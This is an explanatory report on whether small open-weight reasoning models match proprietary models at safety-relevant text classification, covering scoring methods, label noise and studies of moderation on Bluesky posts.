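# Can small open-weight reasoning models match proprietary frontier models at safety-relevant text classification?

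## The models, the tasks and how a gap is scored

Safety-relevant text classification sorts text by whether it breaks a rule about harm. Social networks use it to find threats and abuse in users' posts. Companies that run chatbots use it to block requests for help with a crime and answers that would give that help. There is far more text than human moderators can read. One free tool, the Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*).

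Perspective API returns a number between 0 and 1 for each text. With a large language model, an operator can instead write a policy, a rule in ordinary words that separates violations from permitted text. The operator puts a post beneath the policy and asks the model for a yes or a no. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples and no training on the task.

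The strongest language models are mostly available only as a paid service. Smaller ones are free to download, and some run on a single graphics card. If a small model labels harmful text as accurately as the best hosted one, a clinic can screen messages it isn't allowed to send to an outside company, and a researcher can check a platform's moderation without asking permission. It is hard to tell whether small models are that accurate, partly because studies use the same name for different tasks, and partly because some compare scores in ways that can't show two models are equally good, even if they are.

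### Two kinds of model

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, and run the model on their own machine. The owner of a proprietary model keeps the parameters and lets users send text and receive replies through its own service or a partner's. The owner can change or withdraw the model at any time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 4 Neon are proprietary models from 2026.

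A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Users can switch reasoning off in many recent releases. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B both ways and found that without reasoning it scored 5 points lower on general ability and produced a quarter as much text.

A model counts as small if it fits in the memory of one consumer graphics card. The newest example in early December 2026 is Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) gives its size as 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are used for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation but not memory, because all the parameters still have to be loaded. At 16 bits each, they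 take up 70 gigabytes. Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, reduces that to 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The quantised version runs on one consumer card, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

Several other developers compete with Alibaba at this size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model of 26.4 billion parameters that needs about 20 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. It passes every token through its middle layers three times, so part of its reasoning is never written out. Nanbeige4.3-33B, from the research team of a Chinese recruitment platform, is a dense model, meaning it uses all 33 billion of its parameters on every token (Artificial Analysis, *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index*, 2026). MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is a smaller reasoning model, with 15 billion parameters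 in all, which Artificial Analysis (December 2026) tested on its release. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* ranks Qwen4-35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini highest in general ability among open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters.

General ability is a poor guide to classification, though. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Mini 20 points on the firm's Intelligence Index and GPT-6 Luna 28. The index covers skills such as command-line work, research-level physics and business automation, and a model can be bad at all of these and still recognise a threat. The scale also changes between versions. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives that model, which Alibaba released in August 2026, a score of 52 on version 4.1.1 of the index. It scored 20 on version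 5.

Answering the question requires tests of classification itself, and these lag behind model releases. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 2025 models, including OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5 and its small open-weight gpt-oss-20b, on posts from the social network Bluesky. Newer models of both kinds have since been released, and the gap between them may differ from the gap between the older ones.

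### Four tasks under one name

"Safety classification" can mean any of four jobs, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

The oldest task is moderating user posts. The classifier has to decide whether something a person wrote to or about other people breaks the platform's policy, so the correct label depends on what the policy forbids. Hartmann and colleagues stress that toxicity and hate speech, which researchers often treat as interchangeable, are different. Toxicity covers rude or unreasonable language in general, while hate speech targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. A string of obscenities about a referee is toxic but isn't hate speech, and a courteous paragraph arguing that a religious minority should lose the vote is hate speech but isn't toxic. A classifier that is excellent at spotting rudeness will get both wrong if the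 policy forbids only hate speech.

Screening the prompts that people send to an AI system is a different task, because the harm lies in what the person wants. "Could you please explain how to culture this bacterium at home?" contains no offensive words. The classifier has to identify what an answer would make possible, without flagging the many innocent questions that mention weapons, drugs or suicide.

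Whether an AI system's answer is harmful can depend on the prompt. "Two tablespoons should be enough" is harmless after a question about baking powder and alarming after one about poison. A classifier that screens answers therefore needs the prompt as well, and must judge whether the answer supplies anything dangerous. Developers train guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, to screen both prompts and answers.

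The last task, refusal detection, is to tell whether an AI system declined a request or complied with it. Evaluators need this to count how often a chatbot refuses. A refusal classifier does not measure harm, since a chatbot can refuse a harmless request and comply with a harmful one.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, how much a model's performance can differ between two of these tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner, a dataset with separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals, and then tested it on prompts and answers. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark that contains both, the model with reasoning on caught 88.3% of the harmful prompts but 55.0% of the harmful answers, so the prompt result alone would greatly overstate how well it judges answers. Across all nine test sets, the share of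 safe texts it wrongly flagged ranged from 6.7% to 44.1%, with no change to the model or its decision rule.

"Safety" also often refers to how a model itself responds to requests. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, for example, measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. Classification instead concerns how a model judges text that other people or systems wrote. A model that refuses readily might be worse at classification, because it may decline to label the posts that a moderator most needs labelled.

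### The scores

Each of these tasks requires a yes-or-no answer, so the results of each test can be sorted into four counts. True positives (TP) are violations that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are violations that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless texts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless texts that it does not flag. A text counts as a violation or as harmless according to its reference label, which was usually assigned by one or more people who read the text beforehand.

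Sensitivity, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of violations that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless texts that it leaves alone:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad\qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

The false positive rate is one minus specificity. Precision looks at the matter from the moderator's side of the desk, as the share of flagged texts that really are violations, and F1 combines precision with recall through their harmonic mean:

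$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad\qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier with good recall but very low precision cannot have a high F1. But the formula leaves out true negatives, which makes F1 sensitive to the share of violations in the test set. A program that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the texts are violations and 0.02 if one in a hundred is.

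All of these scores describe a classifier at one setting. Many classifiers produce a number for each text, and the operator picks the threshold above which a text is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses some violations. Chegini and colleagues get such a number from a language model by taking the probabilities it assigns to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word and rescaling them to add up to one. These probabilities are always available when the operator runs the model locally, but a hosted service may return only the word.

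With a number for every text, an evaluator can ask how much the classifier catches once false alarms have to stay under some limit α, for example 1%. This is recall at a fixed false positive rate:

$$\text{recall at } \alpha \;=\; \max_{t \,:\, FPR(t) \,\le\, \alpha} \; \text{recall}(t)$$

where t runs over the possible thresholds. The measure suits an operator who can afford only so many wrongly blocked users, and it can look very different from the ordinary score. The Llama model from the Apple study had an average recall of 76.9% at its default threshold, but with a false positive rate of 15.3%, and when the researchers tightened the threshold to allow 1%, recall fell to 13.8%. It also makes for a fairer comparison. If one model flags more of everything, it will have higher sensitivity and lower specificity than its rival, and neither number alone shows which of them separates harmful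 from harmless text better. Holding the false positive rate equal removes that ambiguity.

### Rare violations

Nearly all posts on most platforms are harmless, which affects how useful a given specificity is. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 posts violate the policy. Two models each have a sensitivity of 90%, so each finds 900 of the 1,000 violations. One has a specificity of 95% and the other 98%. On a leaderboard, both would look like good classifiers with a modest difference between them. The lower rows of the table show the same two models on a test set of the same size in which half the posts are violations.

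| | 95% specificity | 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **1% of posts violate** | | |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 4,950 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 15% | 31% |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy (share of all posts labelled correctly) | 95.0% | 97.9% |
| **50% of posts violate** | | |
| Violations flagged | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 95% | 98% |
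| F1 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

To find 900 violations, a moderator has to read 5,850 posts flagged by the first model but only 2,880 flagged by the second. Yet the two models score almost the same on the balanced test set. Accuracy on the realistic mix is also a poor measure, because a program that never flags anything would score 99%, higher than either model.

The general relation, with π for the share of texts that violate the policy, is

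$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \cdot \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \cdot \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

When π is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, and precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. The real share of violations can be much smaller than 1%. In a sample of 4.34 million English text posts from Bluesky, Chou and colleagues found 261 labels for rudeness, intolerance or threats from the platform's own moderation service, about 6 per 100,000. At that rate, the better of the two models above would have a precision of roughly 0.3%. The true share of violations is surely higher than the share moderators labelled, but it would have to be many times higher for precision to reach a useful level.

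Researchers rarely test on the natural mix of posts, because a random sample of 10,000 posts with 1% violations holds only about 100 violations, too few to measure sensitivity well. They therefore add violations from elsewhere until the set is closer to balanced. This doesn't distort sensitivity, which is computed only on violations, or specificity, which is computed only on the other posts. Precision, F1 and accuracy depend on the mix, so a reader has to recompute them for the platform where the classifier will be used. A classifier's scores can also assume a particular mix. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's output against a dataset that was half toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so a score of 0.8 never meant that a comment on a real site was 80% likely to be toxic.

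Even specificity is less comparable across test sets than its formula suggests, because it depends on which harmless texts are in the test. Random posts are mostly easy to classify because they cover everyday topics such as food, football and the weather. Posts that users report or an earlier filter selects contain far more quarrels, sarcasm and quoted abuse, so the same model will wrongly flag a larger share of the harmless ones.

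### When two scores count as a match

Chou and colleagues report that sensitivity ran from 81% to 97% for the open-weight models and from 72% to 98% for the proprietary ones, with a similar overlap in specificity, and they conclude that the open-weight models match the proprietary ones. They may be right, but overlapping ranges cannot establish it. Suppose a proprietary model catches 98% of rude posts, 91% of intolerant ones and 84% of threats, and an open-weight model catches 95%, 88% and 81%. The two ranges overlap from 84% to 95%, yet the proprietary model scores three points higher in every category. Pooling several models on each side makes the comparison even less informative, since one weak proprietary model extends the range downward and makes the whole group look easier to match, even though a user who can choose a model will not choose the weak one.

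A usable comparison pits one named model against another on the same task and the same texts, and it has to allow for chance. Any test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. For a proportion p that comes from n texts, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a sensitivity of 90% measured on 520 violations, about the number in each category of the Bluesky study, the second term is 0.026. The interval therefore runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. Narrowing it to one point either side of 90% would take about 3,460 violations.

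The formula is unreliable near 100%, and for a perfect score it gives an interval of zero width. In that case, a simple alternative is to divide 3 by the number of texts to get an approximate upper limit on the error rate. A model that correctly passes all of 786 harmless posts could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.4%, or nearly 380 false alarms in the earlier example of 100,000 posts.

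It is tempting to compute an interval for each model and see whether the two overlap. This throws away useful information. When both models have labelled the same texts, most texts cannot help to tell them apart, because both models got them right or both got them wrong. The evidence lies in the texts where only one of them was right. In 1947 the psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test that uses exactly those. Let b be the number of violations that only the larger model catches and c the number that only the smaller one catches. If the two were equally sensitive, b and c would differ only by chance, and the quantity

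$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. (For small counts, statisticians use an exact version that treats each disagreement as the toss of a fair coin.) The same test works for specificity, with harmless texts in place of violations.

If a large proprietary model catches 468 of 520 violations (90.0%) and a small open-weight model catches 452 (86.9%), the pattern of disagreement between them could still vary widely. Two possible patterns appear below.

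| | Similar mistakes | Different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both models catch | 448 | 420 |
| Only the large model catches (b) | 20 | 48 |
| Only the small model catches (c) | 4 | 32 |
| Both miss | 48 | 20 |
| McNemar's χ² | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Large model's lead, with 95% interval | 3.1 points (1.2 to 4.9) | 3.1 points (−0.3 to 6.4) |

In the left-hand column, the small model misses nearly everything the large one misses, plus some other posts. A split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries, so the large model is more sensitive. Comparing the two models' separate intervals, 87.4–92.6% and 84.0–89.8%, would have missed this difference because they overlap. In the right-hand column, the models fail on different posts, and a lead of 16 posts out of 80 disagreements could well be luck.

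Failing to find a difference between two models does not show that they match, since a test on 30 posts would hardly ever detect a difference. A claim of equality needs evidence that any shortfall is small. Medical researchers have long tested for this in trials that ask whether a cheaper or gentler drug works about as well as the standard one. They fix a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest loss they would accept. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lies below that margin. In the same way, a small model matches a large one if the data rule out that it is worse by more than the margin.

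With a margin of five points, the small model passes the non-inferiority test in the left-hand column of the table because its shortfall is at most 4.9 points, even though McNemar's test shows that it is the worse of the two. It fails in the right-hand column, where McNemar's test finds no significant difference, because a shortfall of 6.4 points is still possible. These results are compatible because McNemar's test checks for any difference, while the non-inferiority test checks whether the difference is small enough to accept. The non-inferiority test is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to replace a hosted model with a local one.

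The margin depends on how much each kind of error matters, so each kind needs its own value. In 100,000 posts with 1% violations, a one-point drop in sensitivity means 10 more missed violations, while a one-point drop in specificity means 990 more false alarms. A five-point margin may therefore be tolerable for sensitivity but far too wide for specificity. A stricter margin also requires more data. If two models are truly equally sensitive and disagree on 10% of violations, an evaluator needs roughly 310 violations for an 80% chance of confirming a match within five points, and nearly 2,000 for a match within two. Evaluators must set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always choose one that the favoured model passes.

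Evaluators may also be tempted to choose which models to compare after seeing the results. Comparing three open-weight models with four proprietary ones across three categories, as in the Bluesky study, gives 36 possible pairings. Even if no real differences existed, about two of them would cross the usual threshold for significance by chance. The most striking result picked from all 36 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

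### When the labellers disagree

The reference labels, which the report has treated as correct so far, come from people, and people often disagree about the same post. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers and the platform's moderators agreed with one another on whether a post was rude for 83% to 92% of posts.

As a rough calculation, suppose each labeller independently gets a fraction e of posts wrong. Two labellers then agree on a share 1 − 2e(1 − e) of posts, so 92% agreement implies an error rate of about 4% for each, and 83% agreement implies about 9%. A flawless classifier scored against one such labeller would reach only 91% to 96%, and a score above that ceiling would not mean a better classifier. A model that agrees with the reference on 88% of posts may be making several mistakes in a hundred or hardly any, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

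Errors in the labels also squeeze models together. If a model's true accuracy is a, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the labeller's, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

The first term counts the posts that the model and the labeller both get right, and the second counts those they both get wrong, on which they also agree. The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. At an error rate of 9%, a real difference of 4 points is measured as 3.3, and an evaluator needs about 50% more posts to detect it. Because noisy labels make it easier to report that two models perform alike, studies whose main finding is a match call for particular care.

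Label errors that fall mostly on one class can reverse a ranking of models. If 10% of the posts labelled as violations are in fact harmless, perhaps because moderators acted on mass complaints, a model with a true sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% would have a measured sensitivity of 85.7%. A second model with a true sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 85% would have a measured sensitivity of 86.1%. The second model is worse on both measures but scores higher because it flags more of the harmless posts that were mislabelled as violations.

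The assumption of independent mistakes is generous, since labellers and models tend to misjudge the same ambiguous posts. A model can also learn to reproduce the labellers' judgements, including their errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe this happening with Perspective. Toxicity benchmarks usually took their labels from the same annotation scheme that had produced the tool's training data, so a high score showed that the tool reproduced the scheme but not whether the scheme captured toxicity. Such a model can exceed the ceiling calculated earlier by repeating the labellers' errors, while a rival that judged those posts correctly would lose points.

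Some posts have more than one reasonable label. Bluesky's definition of a rude post includes the words "without constructive purpose", and sensible people can disagree about whether an angry post about a politician has such a purpose. For posts like this, the reference label records how one reader applied the policy, and the score measures how closely a model matches that reader's judgment.

A common response to disagreement among labellers is to score models only on unanimously labelled posts, as Chou and colleagues did alongside their main comparison. The remaining labels are far more reliable, but this excludes the hard posts, where any advantage of a large model over a small one is likely to appear. Two models with equal scores on unanimous posts may therefore still score differently on the rest.

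Correcting the labels doesn't require relabelling everything, because only the posts where the two models disagree affect McNemar's test. The left-hand column of the table has just 24 such posts among its 520, few enough for several people to read slowly, with the policy in front of them and without knowing which model flagged what. With so few posts, a handful of changed labels can alter the result. If the readers decided that 8 of the 20 violations that only the large model caught were harmless, the count would drop from 20 against 4 to 12 against 4, and χ² from 10.7 to 4.0, barely past the threshold. Those 8 posts would also become false alarms for the large model. The readers would also need to check the posts labelled harmless on which the models disagree, since some may be violations that only one model caught.

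## Zero-shot tests on posts from a real platform

In 2023, proprietary models clearly outperformed open-weight ones. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested several language models on 10,000 online comments, half of which human raters had judged toxic. The proprietary models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, labelled 70% to 73% of the comments correctly. Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, labelled 63% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

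Llama 2's 63% accuracy overstates its performance because it covers only the comments for which the model produced a usable answer. The researchers asked for each answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read, and 56% of Llama 2's responses contained no valid JSON. Its precision on the usable answers was 59%. If about half of those comments were toxic, as in the full set, Llama 2 caught roughly 85% of the toxic comments but also flagged nearly 60% of the harmless ones.

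A proprietary model's performance can also change between versions. In a separate experiment on moderators' decisions from 95 Reddit communities, Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's median recall fell from 63% to 40% between its March and June 2023 versions, with the same prompts and comments.

### The Bluesky test

By 2025, small open-weight models could reason before answering, and Chou and colleagues tested whether they had caught up with proprietary frontier models. Bluesky suits such a test because anyone can download its posts, and its moderation service publishes the labels it attaches to them. In August 2025 the researchers found about 1.6 billion posts from 25 million accounts. They drew 4% of the accounts at random and kept only English text posts that opened a thread and contained no links or mentions. Only 202 of these posts were labeled for intolerance, 33 for threats and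 26 for rudeness, so the researchers added labeled posts from the full collection until they had at least 520 with each label. They used random unlabeled posts as the harmless examples.

These three labels come from human moderators. Chou and colleagues inferred this because more than 80% of the labels appeared at least a day after the post. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar delays and notes that Bluesky's transparency report confirms that the labels come from human moderators. Two members of Chou's team then judged the 520 rude posts and 786 unlabelled ones themselves. They did not judge the intolerant and threatening posts, so the moderators' label is the only evidence that those posts broke the rules.

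Seven models classified the posts. The open-weight ones were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. All three are reasoning models that, according to the researchers, fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The proprietary ones were the reasoning models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, and the older, non-reasoning GPT-4o. Each prompt contained Bluesky's one-sentence definition of the label, one post and an instruction to answer yes or no. GPT-5 wrote the prompt template, which may have given it a slight advantage.

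The table gives each model's sensitivity, then specificity, in percent. The rudeness scores cover only posts on which the moderators and both researchers agreed.

| | Rude | Intolerant | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 98 / 94 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 / 95 | 95 / 99 | 95 / 99 |
| Grok 4 | 97 / 93 | 92 / 98 | 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 96 / 96 | 76 / 98 | 72 / 99 |
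| **Open-weight** | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96 / 91 | 97 / 99 | 94 / 99 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 96 / 93 | 82 / 99 | 94 / 99 |
| Qwen3 | 95 / 96 | 82 / 100 | 81 / 100 |

Much of the overlap in sensitivity between the open-weight and proprietary models is due to GPT-4o. Without it, the proprietary models' sensitivity ranges from 92% to 98%. Nemotron falls well below that range on intolerance, as does Qwen3 on intolerance and threats. Of the open-weight models, only gpt-oss-20b performs comparably to the proprietary models on all three labels.

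The abstract also has the pattern of errors backwards. It reports that specificity exceeds sensitivity for rudeness and that the opposite holds for intolerance and threats, but the paper's figures and later text show the reverse. Most of the models lean towards flagging harmless posts as rude, while they miss some intolerance and some threats. Someone who set up a moderation tool based on the abstract would correct for the wrong kind of error.

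Keeping only unanimous posts removes about a fifth of the rudeness test. (When one of three judges dissents, two of the three pairs disagree. The pairs disagreed on 8%, 15% and 17% of posts, which adds up to 40%, so about 20% of posts had a dissenter.) Judging by the published agreement rates, the models matched the moderators' label on only about half of these disputed posts, from roughly 43% for GPT-5 to 62% for Qwen3. Over the whole rudeness test, every model agreed with the moderators on 84% to 89% of posts, with Qwen3 the highest. The proprietary models had no visible advantage on the disputed posts, though it isn't clear what would count as an advantage when people disagree this much.

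### Posts that never reached the model

Chou and colleagues ran GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which puts a content filter in front of the model. When the filter blocked a post, they counted it as a yes. That is reasonable for a moderator, since a blocked post is probably a bad one, but it counts the filter's detections as the model's. The threat test had about 1,000 posts, roughly half of them threats. The filter blocked 255 of the posts sent to GPT-5, 279 sent to Grok 4 and 324 sent to GPT-4o.

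The published figures are enough to estimate how much this mattered. GPT-5's specificity was 99%, so only a handful of the 255 blocked posts could have been harmless, and about 250 must have been threats. That is nearly half of the roughly 520 threats in the test. GPT-5's sensitivity of 98% means that about 510 threats were counted as caught, including the 250 that the filter blocked. GPT-5 itself saw the other 270 and caught about 260 of them, or 96%. The table repeats this calculation for the other models. Its last column shows the lowest and highest sensitivity each model could have had if it had seen every threat.

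| | Posts blocked | Reported sensitivity | Sensitivity on threats the model saw | Possible range without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 255 | 98% | about 96% | 50–98% |
| Grok 4 | 279 | 92% | about 83% | 39–92% |
| GPT-4o | 324 | 72% | about 27% | 11–72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The bottom of each range assumes that the model would have missed every blocked post. This is unlikely, because filters tend to block the most blatant threats, which are the easiest to recognise. Still, Azure's filter caught more than four fifths of the threats credited to GPT-4o, so the 72% figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o itself detects threats.

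Counting blocked posts as a yes can only raise a model's sensitivity, so the filter can't explain why gpt-oss-20b comes close to the proprietary models on threats. Without the filter, the gap might have been even smaller. Customers who buy GPT-5 through Azure get the filter too, so the combined score describes the product they use, but not the model they would get from another provider.

The researchers treated the open-weight models differently, cutting off any response at 10,000 tokens, including reasoning, and excluding the post from the scores if the model had not finished. gpt-oss-20b accounted for nearly all of these exclusions, with 43 posts in the rudeness test, 12 in the intolerance test and 5 in the threat test. A working moderation system would still have to handle such posts. If all of them were violations and the system let them through, gpt-oss-20b's sensitivity would drop from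 97% to 95% on intolerance and from 94% to 93% on threats. Its agreement with the moderators over the whole rudeness test would fall from 84% to 81% at worst.

The three open-weight models failed to finish in only 62 of about 9,900 attempts, and every other response gave a clear yes or no. That is a big improvement on Llama 2's record in 2023. The rise in accuracy since then is harder to interpret, because the comments, the definitions and the labellers all changed between the two studies. Chou and colleagues also drew their harmless posts at random, and most random posts are easy to classify.

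### gpt-oss-20b against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the fairest comparison for gpt-oss-20b because Google's service blocked only one post across all three tests. On threats, Gemini's sensitivity was one point higher, and the two models disagreed on 8% of them. With 520 threats, the 95% interval for Gemini's lead runs from −1.4 to 3.4 points. On intolerance, gpt-oss-20b was two points ahead. It therefore passes the test of being no more than five points worse than Gemini on both labels. The result on threats would be in doubt only if the five dropped posts were all missed threats and the exact figures all favored Gemini more than the rounded ones published.

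GPT-5 is harder to match. It leads gpt-oss-20b by four points on threats, with an interval of about 2 to 6, so the test can't establish that gpt-oss-20b is within five points of it. However, GPT-5's score is for the model and Azure's filter combined.

The clearer weakness of gpt-oss-20b is in detecting rudeness, where it wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless posts, compared with 5% for Gemini. The sample is large enough that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If 1% of posts were rude, about 10% of the posts gpt-oss-20b flagged would be rude, compared with 17% for Gemini, and a moderator would have to read nearly twice as many false alarms. Qwen3 wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless posts, and its sensitivity was three points below Gemini's. The best open-weight model for one label was the worst for another, so users would need to test the models on their own posts to choose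 between them.

It is unclear which Qwen3 model was tested. The paper's text names Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its table of unfinished responses lists Qwen3-4B. The researchers' 24-gigabyte card can hold the 30-billion-parameter model only after quantisation, but can hold the 4-billion one without it. Qwen3's rudeness scores are remarkable for its size if it was the smaller model. If it was the larger one, its extra parameters gave it no advantage over the 9-billion Nemotron on threats, where Qwen3 caught 81% and Nemotron 94%. Chou and colleagues do not seem to have published a later version that clarifies which model they used.

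There is a smaller gap in the evidence about hardware. The paper's conclusion describes models running on a single consumer graphics card, but gpt-oss-20b, the strongest of the three, ran on Amazon's cloud service. Users can download the same weights, though a local copy may run with different settings or numerical precision, and the study didn't compare the two.

### How far to trust the moderators

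The scores for intolerance and threats are based on the assumption that the moderators were right. To check this, Singh and colleagues collected 10.6 million labels from 2025 and had two team members judge 1,000 labelled posts again, with a third to break ties. The reviewers agreed with 89% of the threat labels but only 67% of the intolerance labels and 51% of the rudeness labels.

Missing context explains part of the disagreement. On Bluesky, 96% of the posts with a rudeness label are replies, and the annotators saw each reply without the rest of the thread. Chou and colleagues avoided this problem by using only posts that open a thread. Their test therefore leaves out replies, where nearly all moderated rudeness occurs and where a model would also need to read the thread.

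Replies can't be the whole explanation, though. Singh's sample included 23 thread-opening posts with the intolerance label, and the annotators upheld the label on 14 of them (61%). With so few posts, the interval is wide, about 41% to 81%. Even 81% is hard to reconcile with the Bluesky test, in which GPT-5, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini agreed with the intolerance label 95% to 98% of the time. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would agree with only 80% of them, which is about how often Nemotron and Qwen3 agreed.

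The 15-point lead of gpt-oss-20b over Qwen3 on intolerance may mean that it recognises intolerance better, or only that it flags harsh posts more readily, including ones that a second reader would not have labelled intolerant. Specificity on random posts can't distinguish between these explanations, because so few random posts are borderline. The annotators may also have been too lenient, in which case the high scores do reflect skill at recognising intolerance.

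Labelling errors among the posts treated as harmless matter less. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues found 17 violations of the kinds that moderators label by hand, none of which the moderators had labelled. Unlabelled violations at that rate would lower a good model's measured specificity by less than two points.

### Newer models on the same platform

Largely the same group of researchers later tested models from 2026. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 4,000 Bluesky posts, with images as well as text. The researchers labelled every post themselves instead of relying on the platform. The best open-weight models in the test, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, were compared with two proprietary models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. All four reasoned before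 answering. The prompt contained about 3,000 words of policy, while Chou and colleagues had used one sentence.

A thousand of the posts were a random sample. Another thousand had no label from Bluesky but closely resembled posts that did. The researchers judged 35% of these to be violations, so they make a much harder test. The table again gives sensitivity, then specificity, in percent. The specificities were calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

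| | Random posts | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67 / 97.7 | 88 / 84 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62 / 98.1 | 84 / 83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67 / 98.7 | 87 / 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58 / 96.8 | 86 / 82 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that open-weight models can match frontier ones. Gemma 4 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Terra in every column. It was about as sensitive as Gemini 3.5 Flash but raised more false alarms in both sets.

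The random posts provide little evidence of a difference between Gemma 4 and Gemini. The published recall figures are all multiples of 1/24, so the sample apparently contained only 24 violations. Each model caught 16 of them, a recall of 67%, but the margin of error is 19 points either way, too imprecise to be of much use for comparing recall. Gemma 4's F1 is lower (0.52 against 0.60) entirely because it raised 22 false alarms and Gemini raised 13. That difference would be statistically significant under McNemar's test only if Gemma 4 also wrongly flagged at least 7 of the 13 harmless posts that Gemini did. The four-point gap on the lookalikes is probably real, since it is based on about 650 harmless posts.

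On a third set, a thousand posts labeled by Bluesky, the four models performed almost identically, each with an F1 of 0.92. The researchers judged 16% of these posts to be harmless, and the models' precision and recall imply that each model flagged two thirds to three quarters of those, compared with 1% to 3% of harmless random posts. So when a moderator had labeled a post that the researchers judged harmless, the models usually matched the moderator. This makes the stricter reading of the intolerance scores more plausible, since models can reach 97% agreement with the moderators partly by applying a similarly severe standard. The evidence is indirect, because six of the nine labels in this benchmark mostly concern sexual or graphic images and only three concern hostile speech.

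Refusals were far rarer than on Azure a year earlier. Gemini's highest refusal rate was 0.7%, on the set with Bluesky's labels, and the open-weight models refused no posts.

The open-weight models in this test were small only in a loose sense. Majumdar and colleagues ran them on an H200, a data-centre card with several times the memory of a consumer card. Gemma 4 31B would need quantisation to fit on a consumer card, which might lower its scores. The proprietary models were not the strongest available either. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, and both companies have since released newer models.

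Two of the researchers also independently judged which model had made the better decision on the posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 labeled differently. Their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two researchers preferred the same decision in just 40% of cases.

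## Tests in which the model must apply a written policy

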